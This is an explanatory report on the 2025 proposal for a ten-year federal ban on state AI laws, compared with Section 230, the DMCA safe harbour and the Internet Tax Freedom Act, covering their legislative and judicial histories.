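# Lessons from long-running internet liability shields for ten-year bans on state AI regulation

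## What the internet shields did and what the AI moratorium proposed

In the late 1990s the United States Congress passed laws that protected young internet companies from certain lawsuits and certain state taxes. In 2025 Congress considered protecting another young industry, artificial intelligence, by forbidding the fifty states to enforce their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected the proposal, but both sides had used the history of the internet to argue their case. They disagreed about whether years of legal protection let an industry mature, so that lawmakers who by then understand it can write good rules, or let it grow so large and so used to the protection that nobody can govern it well afterwards. The second outcome is usually called lock-in, meaning that an early rule becomes costly or politically hard to change.

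In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide for the free-market R Street Institute, Frazier and Thierer (2025) argued that American internet policy succeeded because Congress did not try to solve every hypothetical problem before online business could grow. The liberal Center for American Progress, in *The House Is Close To Passing a Moratorium on State Efforts* (2025), granted that the early laws helped internet companies multiply. But it also reported the view that these laws created a culture of immunity that led to some of the industry's worst abuses, and it called the 1990s a cautionary tale.

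### Three protections from the 1990s

Congress enacted Section 230 on 8 February 1996. It protects intermediaries, firms that carry or host what others say or sell, such as forums, search engines and marketplaces. Its core rule is that nobody may treat an intermediary as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on a forum, the victim can sue the user but cannot sue the forum for publishing it. A second rule protects firms that remove material in good faith. Federal criminal law and communications privacy law still apply, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. Section 230 has no end date, and courts soon interpreted it broadly.

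Section 230 also leaves intellectual property law alone, so internet firms still faced copyright suits over what their users uploaded. Congress dealt with that on 28 October 1998, in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, it shields four types of online service from having to pay money for their users' infringement if they cooperate with copyright owners to remove infringing material quickly and meet certain other conditions. This kind of conditional protection is called a safe harbour. One condition is a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Courts expect the policy to work a reasonable amount of the time, not perfectly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) Safe Harbor Provisions for Online Service Providers* (2020). Section 512 has no end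 date either.

The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which became law a week before section 512, protected firms and their customers from state and local governments rather than from people who might sue them. For three years, those governments could not impose new taxes on internet access. They also could not impose "multiple" taxes on electronic commerce (two states taxing the same sale, for example) or "discriminatory" ones, which fall on an online sale but not on its offline equivalent. According to Maguire and Noto's *Internet Taxation* (2005), the act spared access taxes that a state had "generally imposed and actually enforced" before 1 October 1998. Such an exemption for rules older than a ban is called a grandfather clause. The act also had a sunset clause, meaning it would expire in October 2001 unless Congress renewed it. In the meantime, according to Buchalter's *Congress Debates Moratorium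 on Internet Taxation*, an advisory commission that included state and local representatives had 18 months to study the question and report. Congress renewed the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.

### The House text of May 2025

The AI moratorium was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee released their part of the bill on 11 May 2025 and approved it three days later, without a hearing on the moratorium. The bill moved under budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass fiscal legislation by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Taxes and spending dominated the debate, so the vote is a poor measure of how many members wanted the moratorium.

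That clause was Section 43201(c). The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the ban, reproduces the text in its *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). For ten years from enactment, the clause would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law of their own "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Because it barred enforcement, it would have suspended existing laws as well as new ones. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reported that the words "limiting, restricting", the reference to interstate commerce and an exception for criminal penalties were added after the draft left committee. A committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and were meant to keep child sexual abuse laws enforceable.

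The moratorium's definitions covered much more than chatbots. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs on AI "in whole or in part". An automated decision system was any process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. A bank's credit-scoring formula would qualify even if nobody at the bank considered it AI. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a later report for the Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) objected that the terms could cover virtually any computational tool.

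Much therefore depended on the exceptions, which were oddly drafted. One test concerned laws whose main purpose and effect was to promote AI, for example by streamlining permits. Another concerned laws that put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax) unless federal law imposed it or a generally applicable law did so on equal terms. A generally applicable law, such as fraud or negligence law, covers everyone alike and does not single out a technology. A third test let states charge reasonable, cost-based fees.

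Frazier and Thierer treated these as separate ways for a state law to survive, and so told readers that ordinary consumer protection law could still apply to AI. But the drafters joined the tests with "and", so, read literally, a law had to pass all of them, and a general fraud statute does not have helping AI as its main purpose. The fraud statute would then survive only if a court decided that it was not "regulating" AI, a word the bill left undefined. Frazier and Thierer thought courts might resolve such doubts through the presumption against preemption, the rule that Congress does not displace the states' traditional powers unless it clearly means to. That may not help, because the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, as Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) reported in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for Congress. They added that since 2016 several federal appeals courts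 have held that the presumption no longer covers statutes with an explicit preemption clause, and the moratorium was such a clause.

*Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025), written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposed the moratorium, examines how the proposal would have affected enacted state laws. It would likely have blocked an Illinois law that forbids employers to use AI in discriminatory ways and requires them to tell employees when they use it, as well as a Utah law on disclosing generative AI to consumers. The Texas privacy act was a less clear case, because it lets people opt out of automated profiling but does not name AI as its target. A California law on state agencies' own use of generative AI would probably have survived, since it does not regulate anything in interstate commerce. These are one analyst's predictions about a text that no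 court ever interpreted, but they show that the uncertainty lay mostly with privacy and other broadly written technology laws.

### How the Senate rewrote it and then removed it

In the Senate, the obstacle was the Byrd rule, which bars provisions from reconciliation bills if they have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. A flat ban on state laws looked like such a provision. So on 5 June Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, released a version tied to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a fund of about $42 billion that pays states to extend internet service. His text, printed in the Transparency Coalition's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to the programme, allowed spending on AI infrastructure, and withheld money from states that did not comply with the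 ban. It dropped the criminal-law exception but stated that a generally applicable law could be "a body of common law", the judge-made rules that include negligence.

One subsection withheld funds, but the next barred every "eligible entity", in effect every state, from enforcing its AI laws for ten years, even if it took none of the new money. On 25 June, Cruz's office revised the text so that the ban applied to states that received funds after enactment. The revision also replaced the word "moratorium" with "temporary pause", as Axios (2025) reported, but kept the ten-year term.

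A dispute followed over how much money a state would risk. Cruz described the pause as voluntary, saying that a state that wanted part of the new $500 million would agree to pause its AI laws and other states could ignore the offer. The Center for American Progress, in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), answered that the restriction covered money made available under "this section", meaning the statute behind the entire broadband programme. Every state would also have to certify compliance in its regular reports, and the Commerce Department could take back grants already awarded. The textual argument was good, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, reportedly told Cruz within a day that the language needed rewriting. By the think tank's own account, the next draft, on 27 June, met nearly all of these objections.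 The parliamentarian then cleared it again.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to keep her state's law protecting musicians' voices and likenesses from AI imitation. On the last weekend of June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years and listed kinds of law that states could go on enforcing, including those on child online safety and rights of publicity. But these laws had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden", according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, warned that this phrase would lead to lawsuits and fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the pause, thought the longer list made those laws more likely to survive. Blackburn withdrew from the compromise late on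 Monday 30 June, saying the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment from Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, that struck the whole provision. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. Opposition to the idea of a moratorium was weaker than the count suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike once the deal had collapsed, and Alvarez, who opposed the ban, attributed its defeat to the way its sponsors had reshaped it to fit the reconciliation rules, not to near-unanimous dislike of limits on state AI law. President Trump signed the bill on 4 July without the moratorium, and by November Republican leaders in Congress were looking for another bill to carry it.

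### Who wanted it and who did not

Support came mostly from business. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Consumer Technology Association, manufacturers and retailers all endorsed Cruz's provision, and the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* also included a startup group that called compliance with many state regimes "a complete barrier to entry". Google, Meta and OpenAI had already asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws. A few Democrats were sympathetic, including Governor Jared Polis of Colorado. Supporters based their case on the number of AI bills. Legislators, nearly all of them in the states, had introduced more than 1,000 in the first five months of 2025. Supporters said a pause would give Congress time to write one national standard. In effect, they were asking for a learning period, a time without new rules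 in which regulators see how a technology develops.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who supported the moratorium, said that states with their own privacy laws had fought a federal privacy law out of "creative ownership" of their frameworks. He argued that the same would happen with AI if states legislated first. On this view, early state rules are as hard to undo as early legal protections for companies.

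The opposition was broader and crossed party lines. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the proposal, and 260 Republican and 259 Democratic state legislators signed a joint letter against it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, opposed it, as did the Center for American Progress. Opponents responded to the figure of 1,000 bills by pointing out that most bills die. The Center for American Progress noted that IAPP's tracker of substantial, cross-sector AI laws for private firms listed only five enacted laws. Industry had fiercely attacked only one of them, Colorado's, which had not yet taken full effect. Opponents also objected that the states would give up their laws and get no federal rules in exchange.

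### Shield, moratorium and preemption

Much of the argument in 2025 conflated liability shields, regulatory moratoriums, and preemption. A liability shield stops people from suing a firm for certain harms, or limits what they can win, so it matters after somebody has been hurt. A regulatory moratorium bars a government from making or enforcing rules on a subject for a stated time. It matters chiefly before the harm, when a legislature would otherwise tell firms how to build or test a product. Preemption is federal law displacing state law, and Congress can use it to create a shield or a moratorium. Section 230 preempts state lawsuits, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act preempts state taxes. Section 512 mostly needs no preemption because it limits claims under copyright law, which is already federal.

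A case that House members discussed in May 2025 shows how a liability shield differs from the moratorium. A 14-year-old Florida boy had died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot, and a federal judge had allowed a lawsuit blaming the company to go forward. A liability shield for chatbot companies could have ended that suit. The moratorium, as its supporters read it, would have allowed the suit as long as it relied on general law such as negligence or product liability. But it would have stopped Florida from enforcing a new statute on how companies must design chatbots for children. The 2025 text also blocked civil liability that a state created specifically for AI, as Utah's law had done, so the moratorium would have worked as a shield against those claims.

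Commentators disagreed about whether the proposal counted as preemption. Frazier and Thierer called it express preemption, since it expressly barred states from enforcing certain laws. The Center for American Progress said it was not preemption "in the traditional sense", because Congress was offering no federal law to replace the state ones. Frazier and Thierer are right about the legal form, but the objection is about substance, which is usually discussed in terms of floors and ceilings. Under floor preemption, states may be stricter than the federal rule. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organisation, gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which overrides weaker state pollution standards and allows tougher ones. Under ceiling preemption, states may not go further than federal law. The AI moratorium would have been a ceiling on AI-specific state rules with hardly any federal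 AI rules in place. Its list of exceptions softened it by serving as a savings clause, the wording in a federal statute that specifies which state laws survive.

| | What it blocks | Who is bound | Length | Conditions on firms | What replaces the blocked law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (1996) | Suits that treat an intermediary as publisher of others' content | People who sue; state and local governments | No end date | Almost none | No new duty on the firm; the original author stays liable |
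| Section 512 (1998) | Money awards for users' copyright infringement | Copyright owners | No end date | Prompt removal, repeat-infringer policy and others | A notice-and-removal system |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | New access taxes; multiple or discriminatory taxes on e-commerce | State and local governments | Three years, later permanent | Few: commercial sites with material harmful to minors had to restrict minors' access; access providers had to offer customers screening software | Nothing; a commission to study the question |
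| AI moratorium, House text (2025, not enacted) | Enforcement of state laws that regulate AI | State and local governments | Ten years | None | Nothing; federal law and, on supporters' reading, general state law continue |

The tax act is the closest precedent in form, which is why supporters of the moratorium relied on it. Both measures restricted governments rather than private plaintiffs, had a fixed term, and put no federal rule in place of what they blocked. But the tax act covered one well-defined activity, as Alvarez pointed out, while the moratorium reached employment, health care, housing and elections. The tax act also spared the access taxes that states were already collecting, while the 2025 text would have suspended AI laws already in force. In 1998 Congress also set up a commission with a deadline, but the 2025 text did not assign anyone to study or draft anything during the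 ten years, even though supporters said the pause was meant to allow time to write a national standard.

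## How Section 230 and the copyright safe harbour worked

The core rule of Section 230 is one sentence of 26 words. The word "immunity" appears nowhere in the statute. Judges introduced it, and their reading of the rule grew out of a problem in libel law that two lawsuits against online services had exposed by 1995.

### Libel law and the forum that moderated

Under the common law, liability for passing on a libel depended on how much control a person had over it. A newspaper that printed a reader's false accusation was a publisher, and was liable even if nobody there had noticed the accusation. A bookshop or newsstand was a distributor, liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the material was defamatory. A telephone company, which only carried the words, was not liable.

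CompuServe won *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) in a New York federal court without a trial. Its electronic library included a newsletter called Rumorville, which carried statements that another business considered libellous. An outside contractor managed that part of the service, and CompuServe had no chance to read the newsletter before it went up. The judge found that CompuServe had no more editorial control than a public library, book store or newsstand, in a passage that the Digital Media Law Project quotes. The test was therefore whether CompuServe "knew or had reason to know" of the statements, according to extracts printed in the hacker magazine Phrack.

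Four years later a state judge reached the opposite result for a company that had done more to moderate its boards. In October 1994 an unidentified user of Prodigy, a network with at least two million subscribers, posted messages on its "Money Talk" board accusing the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Prodigy had advertised itself as a family-oriented service and likened itself to a newspaper. Its software screened every post for offensive language, and it contracted with "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, held that these choices made Prodigy a publisher. He agreed with *Cubby* and thought that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores and libraries, but he found that Prodigy had forfeited that treatment by its "conscious choice, to gain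 the benefits of editorial control".

Under the two rulings, a forum that removed nothing was protected like a bookshop, while one that tried to keep out obscenity was liable like a newspaper for whatever it missed. Ain had anticipated the complaint that this would discourage moderation, writing that it "incorrectly presumes that the market will refuse to compensate" a network for its extra control and extra risk. Prodigy's paying subscribers gave his argument some support, but its moderators were bound to miss some libels among 60,000 messages a day.

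The ruling did not last. According to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995), Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit that October after Prodigy offered a qualified apology. The firm also agreed not to oppose Prodigy's attempt to have the decision overturned. A later New York ruling, which FindLaw reproduces, cleared Prodigy in another libel case because it had played no part in spreading the message. The judges observed that nobody would hold Xerox liable for a libel copied on one of its leased machines. New York's courts might have fixed the problem on their own, but Congress acted first.

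### What Cox and Wyden wrote

Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, sponsored a provision called "Online Family Empowerment" to undo the Stratton Oakmont ruling. Cox criticised the ruling on the House floor (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The two also wanted an alternative to a Senate plan to punish people for sending indecent material online. Wyden complained that the Senate was trying to put "the Government rather than the private sector" in charge of protecting children (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Section 230*, 2024). Congress passed both approaches together as the Communications Decency Act. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down two of the provisions that imposed liability directly, but Section 230 stayed in force.

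The publisher-or-speaker rule in subsection (c)(1) is broader than the subsection's heading in the U.S. Code, which refers to "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening of offensive material. The rule applies to any "provider or user of an interactive computer service" and to any information from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is, roughly, anything that gives multiple users access to a computer server. Courts have put Google, Facebook, Amazon and Craigslist in that category, along with broadband companies, libraries and employers. An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. One company can be both, as when a newspaper's website provides its own articles and hosts readers' comments. The shield then covers it only for the comments.

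Subsection (c)(2) protects providers and users who in good faith remove material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It also protects firms that supply filtering tools. Subsection (c)(2) is the most direct response to *Stratton Oakmont*, but it has mattered less than (c)(1), because courts have read (c)(1) to cover decisions to take material down as well as to leave it up, and (c)(1) contains no good-faith test.

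Subsection (e) lists the exceptions, some of which are narrower than their labels suggest. The criminal-law exception covers only federal crimes, so Congress had to mention state prosecutions expressly when it added the sex-trafficking exception in 2018. Under (e)(3), states may enforce any law that is "consistent with this section", but "no liability may be imposed" under a state or local law that is inconsistent with it. Libel, negligence and product liability are almost entirely state law, so that prohibition turns a rule about who counts as a publisher into a bar on lawsuits.

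None of this settled what happens to a host that knows about a libel and does nothing. Section 230 mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors.

### Why the court protected a host that knew

On 25 April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The post told buyers to call "Ken" at the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who ran a business from his home in Seattle. Zeran received angry calls and death threats. He phoned AOL that day, and an employee promised to remove the post but refused to print a retraction. More advertisements appeared over the next four days while AOL staff assured Zeran that they would soon close the account. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, and the next day an Oklahoma City radio announcer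 read the first post on air and urged listeners to phone.

Zeran sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts, refusing to retract them and failing to screen for new ones. He did not sue the author, whom he said he could not identify because AOL kept inadequate records. The posts were older than Section 230, but the court held that the law governed any suit filed after it took effect in February 1996, and Zeran filed his that April.

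Zeran argued mainly that Congress had abolished publisher liability but left distributor liability alone, so AOL, like a newsstand, could be liable once he had told it what it was carrying. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected this argument for a three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He reasoned that in libel law everyone who takes part in spreading a statement publishes it. A distributor is a publisher judged by a milder standard, so a bar on treating AOL as a publisher covers both kinds of liability. A complaint does not change this, because a service that receives one must decide whether to publish, edit or withdraw the post, and those are a publisher's decisions.

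Wilkinson also thought that liability on notice would defeat the purposes of the law. A service would have to investigate each complaint, judge whether the post was defamatory and decide quickly whether to risk a lawsuit. Since it could be liable for leaving a message up but not for removing it, it would have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", whether they were true or false. Anyone who disliked another person's speech could start this process for free by sending a complaint. Services would also stop looking for bad material, since whatever their moderators found would count as knowledge, a milder form of the disincentive to moderate that *Stratton Oakmont* had created.

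Critics have attacked the decision ever since. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL: Why the Fourth Circuit is Wrong* objected that the judges found a broad aim of promoting free speech in a provision that Congress had written to encourage screening. That is a little unfair, because the statute's findings praise the internet as a forum for political discourse, and its stated policies include keeping the online market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The court's reading of "publisher" is easier to fault. Congress was answering a decision that had turned on whether Prodigy was a publisher or a distributor, so it could well have used the word in the narrower sense. Brookings' *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* argues more broadly that courts have applied the law far beyond what its drafters intended.

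*The Test of Time* (2016), a retrospective by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reported that every other federal circuit nonetheless adopted a broad interpretation similar to Wilkinson's over the following two decades. California's Supreme Court rejected the distributor argument in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), and the First Circuit held in 2007 that immunity continues after notice. Congress did not override these rulings, although its silence is weak evidence that members agreed with them.

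### The three-part test and the early exit

The Congressional Research Service's *How Broad A Shield?* sets out the three-part test that most courts now use to decide whether Section 230 protects a defendant. The defendant must be a provider or user of an interactive computer service, someone else must have provided the information behind the claim, and the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of that information.

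The question about publishing causes the most difficulty because plaintiffs can describe the same injury in many ways. Judges therefore consider the duty the defendant allegedly broke, whatever the claim is called. According to the privacy group EPIC's summary of *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman sued after her ex-boyfriend posted fraudulent profiles of her and Yahoo left them up. The court dismissed her negligence claim because removing profiles is what a publisher does. But she could sue over a Yahoo employee's broken promise to remove them, because the promise itself created that duty.

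The Ninth Circuit applied the test broadly in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). Members of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, sought at least $150 billion from Facebook's owner for its alleged part in the violence against them. They described Facebook as a defective product that rewarded hateful posts with likes, amplified those posts and gave users no way to report them in Burmese. Nobody disputed that Meta ran an interactive computer service. The judges rejected the suit, holding that choosing which posts to show people is publishing, whatever the claim is called, and that Meta had not materially contributed to the content of the posts. Yet all three wrote or joined separate opinions saying that their court's precedents had stretched the statute too far.

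These cases usually end before discovery, when each side must hand over documents and testimony. A defendant can ask the judge to assume that everything in the complaint is true and rule in its favour anyway. That seldom works for a newsstand whose defence is that it did not know, because what it knew is a question of fact and the plaintiff can demand the records. Under *Zeran*, knowledge is irrelevant. The complaint will normally show that the defendant runs a website and that somebody else wrote the post, which leaves little to investigate. Zeran lost this way, and the appeal judges never had to settle the dispute over when AOL had removed the first post.

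Section 230 is an affirmative defence, which a defendant must ordinarily raise and prove, and the *Barnes* judges at first wrote that a company could not use it to have a case dismissed at the outset. They withdrew that passage after the consumer group Public Citizen and several civil liberties groups asked them to. Early dismissal greatly helps a volunteer who runs a small forum, since discovery can cost more than anything a jury would award. It also means that plaintiffs seldom see a large company's internal records of what its staff knew about a harm.

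### One false post under two rules

Suppose a user of a town forum posts an invented story that a local caterer gave forty wedding guests food poisoning. The caterer emails the forum's owner a letter from the couple saying that nobody fell ill. The owner believes the letter but does nothing, and over the next month the caterer loses three contracts.

Under distributor liability, the owner is not liable for harm done before Monday, since he neither knew nor had reason to know that the post was false. After Monday he knows, so the caterer can sue for the harm done from then on, demand the forum's emails in discovery and ask a jury to decide what he knew. The easiest way for the owner to avoid this is to delete the post as soon as the email arrives. But he would have the same reason to delete it if the story were true and the caterer's letter were a forgery, because checking takes time and he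 loses nothing by deleting.

Under *Zeran* the judge asks the three questions. The forum is an interactive computer service, someone else wrote the post, and the claim blames the owner for not removing it. The claim against the owner therefore fails, and it would fail even if he had admitted in writing that he knew the story was a lie. The caterer can still sue the author, if she can find out who that is. She would also have a case against the owner if he had written part of the accusation himself, and perhaps if he had promised to delete it.

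Suppose the post also included a photograph the caterer took of her buffet. Section 230 does not affect copyright law, so she can use a procedure for the photograph that is not available for the lie.

### Notice and takedown

Copyright law penalises even accidental infringement, so the section 512 safe harbour mattered a great deal to online services. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the safe harbour covers four types of service: those that merely transmit data, store it temporarily, host material for users or provide search tools. To qualify, all four must have a repeat-infringer policy and must not interfere with standard technical measures that copyright owners use to protect their works.

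A host must also have no actual knowledge of the infringement and no awareness of facts that make it apparent, which lawyers call red-flag knowledge. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It has no general duty to monitor, but it must remove material "expeditiously" after receiving a proper notice. The notice must identify the work and give enough information to locate the copy, and many companies and some courts insist on the exact web address of every file.

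The user can reply with a counter-notice stating that the removal was a mistake. Unless the copyright owner then files a lawsuit, the host must restore the material after ten to fourteen business days. Anyone who knowingly makes a false statement in either kind of notice is liable for damages, though courts do not hold people liable for carelessness alone. A host that fails a condition loses the safe harbour, and ordinary copyright law then decides whether it is liable.

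Two years after Section 230, Congress set up much the same kind of notice-based liability for copyright that the Fourth Circuit had just called an impossible burden for libel. This is limited evidence that such a system would have worked for libel, because Congress gave copyright a form of notice, a right of reply and a penalty for lying, and distributor liability has none of these. A false accusation is also harder to judge than a copied song, because the host would have to find out what actually happened.

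The copyright system therefore gives a partial test of Wilkinson's predictions. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) combined confidential interviews and surveys with two close examinations of takedown notices. One used a sample of about 1,800 of the 108 million requests that Google Search received over six months in 2013 (Copyright Evidence, *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*). Nearly 30 per cent of the sampled requests were of questionable validity, and about one in 25 targeted material that did not match the work the sender had identified. The automated systems that send most large batches tended to misidentify works. Notices from small senders more often rested on weak legal claims (Copyright Evidence, *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*).

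A doubtful removal request can still be valid, and a sample of requests to one search engine in 2013 cannot show how often hosts removed lawful posts. Still, Wilkinson was right that a complaint system that costs little to use attracts many bad complaints. He was too pessimistic about the burden on services. Many kept handling notices by hand, some large ones automated the work, and a few began filtering uploads, which the law does not require.

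### What the conditions bought and what they cost

The conditions gave copyright owners a way to get infringing copies removed without going to court, and gave services predictable rules. Karaganis and Urban credited the arrangement with leaving fairly broad room for innovation in search and in services built on users' uploads. One entrepreneur told them that notice and takedown was "written into the DNA" of the sector.

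Copyright owners told the Copyright Office, which reviewed section 512 between 2015 and 2020, of a "whack-a-mole" problem in which files reappear soon after removal. The volume of uploads makes this worse. By May 2019, users were uploading 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Independent artists have to send notices one at a time through forms that differ from company to company. Authors Alliance (2020) reported that user groups, by contrast, thought the system does too little for people whose lawful material is removed by mistake. The Office considered the wait for a post to return under the counter-notice procedure too long for legitimate speech and too short for an owner to prepare a federal lawsuit.

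The Office concluded that the balance Congress had struck was now "tilted askew" against copyright owners. It blamed much of this on court decisions that had stretched the hosting safe harbour to activities merely related to storage, and had accepted repeat-infringer policies that companies never wrote down or showed to their users. Courts had also read the knowledge conditions narrowly, so that a host could be broadly aware of piracy on its service and keep its protection. The Office recommended clarifying these points but did not call for wholesale change. Its conclusion depends heavily on testimony from interested parties because, as the Office acknowledged, companies keep most takedown data private.

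Section 512's conditions also lead to litigation over whether a host met them. What the host knew, how quickly it acted and whether its policy was reasonable are questions of fact, so hosts can seldom end a lawsuit as early under section 512 as under Section 230. A company that meets every condition may still have to go through discovery to prove it.

The repeat-infringer condition led to the largest fight. Sony and other music companies sued Cox Communications, an internet access provider, over customers who shared pirated songs. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), a monitoring firm had sent Cox more than 163,000 infringement notices, and the music companies argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who did not pay their bills. A jury awarded the music companies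 $1 billion. An appeals court rejected vicarious liability, which applies to a company that profits from infringement it could control, and ordered a new calculation of damages. It upheld contributory liability, which applies to a company that helps others infringe.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that finding too. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) explains that the majority limited contributory liability to companies that intend their service to be used for infringement, as shown by actively encouraging it or selling a service tailored to it, so continuing to serve known infringers is not enough. All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have kept an older, wider test of whether the company had materially contributed to the infringement.

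The ruling weakened the reason for complying with section 512 without changing its text. A safe harbour is useful only to a company that would otherwise face liability. Hosts still have reason to answer takedown notices, since copyright owners can sue them for direct or vicarious infringement. An access provider that sells an ordinary connection and does not encourage piracy now faces much less legal risk if it ignores the notices and keeps repeat infringers as customers.

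## How a three-year ban on internet taxes became permanent

The Internet Tax Freedom Act was the only one of the three protections from the 1990s with an end date, so Congress had to keep voting on whether to continue it. Congress extended the ban eight times and then removed the end date. States still cannot tax internet access, 28 years after the act became law.

### What the ban covered

In practice the act mainly stops states and cities from adding sales tax to the monthly bill for internet access, whether they would charge the tax to the customer or the provider. A company that sells telephone service and internet access for one price can still claim the exemption for the internet access if its ordinary business records show what that part costs.

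The other two prohibitions protect online sales. In an example from the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, a book ordered through a bookshop's website cannot carry a higher tax than the same book bought in the shop, though a state may tax both. A state may also tax novels and exempt textbooks when people buy both online, because the ban covers only differences between online and offline sales. Despite the ban on multiple taxes, the state, county and city where a sale takes place may each tax it, and a second state may do so if it gives credit for tax paid to the first.

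Providers still pay tax on their income and property, and states can still charge them for emergency-call services. The act also did not settle whether an online shop in another state had to collect sales tax. The Supreme Court had limited states' power to require this in 1992 on constitutional grounds, and people often confuse that ruling with the act.

### The pause that produced no tax system

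In 1998 the sponsors described the ban as a time-out during which states and companies would agree on how to tax the internet. *Congress Should End*, a 2014 Center on Budget and Policy Priorities paper against a permanent ban, quotes a Senate committee report that called a temporary moratorium "necessary to facilitate the development of a fair and uniform taxing scheme". It also cites Jill Lesser of America Online, who told Congress that her company was not trying to make the internet "a tax-free zone" and that she imagined its revenues would be taxable in some way once the rules were clear.

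Congress assigned a 19-member commission to find those rules, with three members from the federal government, eight from state and local governments, and eight from business and consumer groups. A recommendation needed a two-thirds majority of 13 votes, so either group of eight could block anything by voting together. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the internet access companies never proposed a uniform definition of access or any rule that would have allowed a tax. They and the other business members voted instead for a package that included a permanent ban. This is an opponent's account, but it makes sense because the companies already had the exemption, and any agreement on taxes would have left them worse off.

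The commission's 18 months ended in April 2000. That month, with a year and a half left on the ban, senators held a hearing on extending it through 2006 (Senate Commerce Committee, *S. 2255, a Bill to Amend the Internet Tax Freedom Act*, 2003). Members of both houses had introduced other extension bills, some of which would have made the ban permanent, according to Mazerov's *A Five-Year Extension of The Internet Tax "Moratorium"*.

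| Date | Law that carried the ban | Ban ran until | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | Part of a large spending law | October 2001 | Original ban, with a commission to study taxes |
| November 2001 | Separate act | November 2003 | Nothing |
| December 2004 | Separate act | November 2007 | Ban covers DSL (broadband over phone lines); states may tax internet telephone calls |
| October 2007 | Separate act | November 2014 | New definition of access; states that had dropped access taxes cannot revive them |
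| September 2014 | Stopgap spending law | 11 December 2014 | Nothing |
| December 2014 | Annual spending law | October 2015 | Nothing |
| September 2015 | Stopgap spending law | 11 December 2015 | Nothing |
| December 2015 | Stopgap spending law | 22 December 2015 | Nothing |
| December 2015 | Annual spending law | October 2016 | Nothing |
| February 2016 | Trade enforcement law | No end date | Grandfather clause to end on 30 June 2020 |

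Only the renewals of 2004 and 2007 changed the ban's terms, and the states gained something in both. In 2004 they kept the right to tax telephone calls made over the internet. In 2007 Congress added wording to protect broad business taxes in Ohio, Texas and Washington. Mark (2007), in *Internet Access Tax Ban*, reported that state and local governments supported a temporary ban but opposed a permanent one, while technology executives wanted the ban made permanent.

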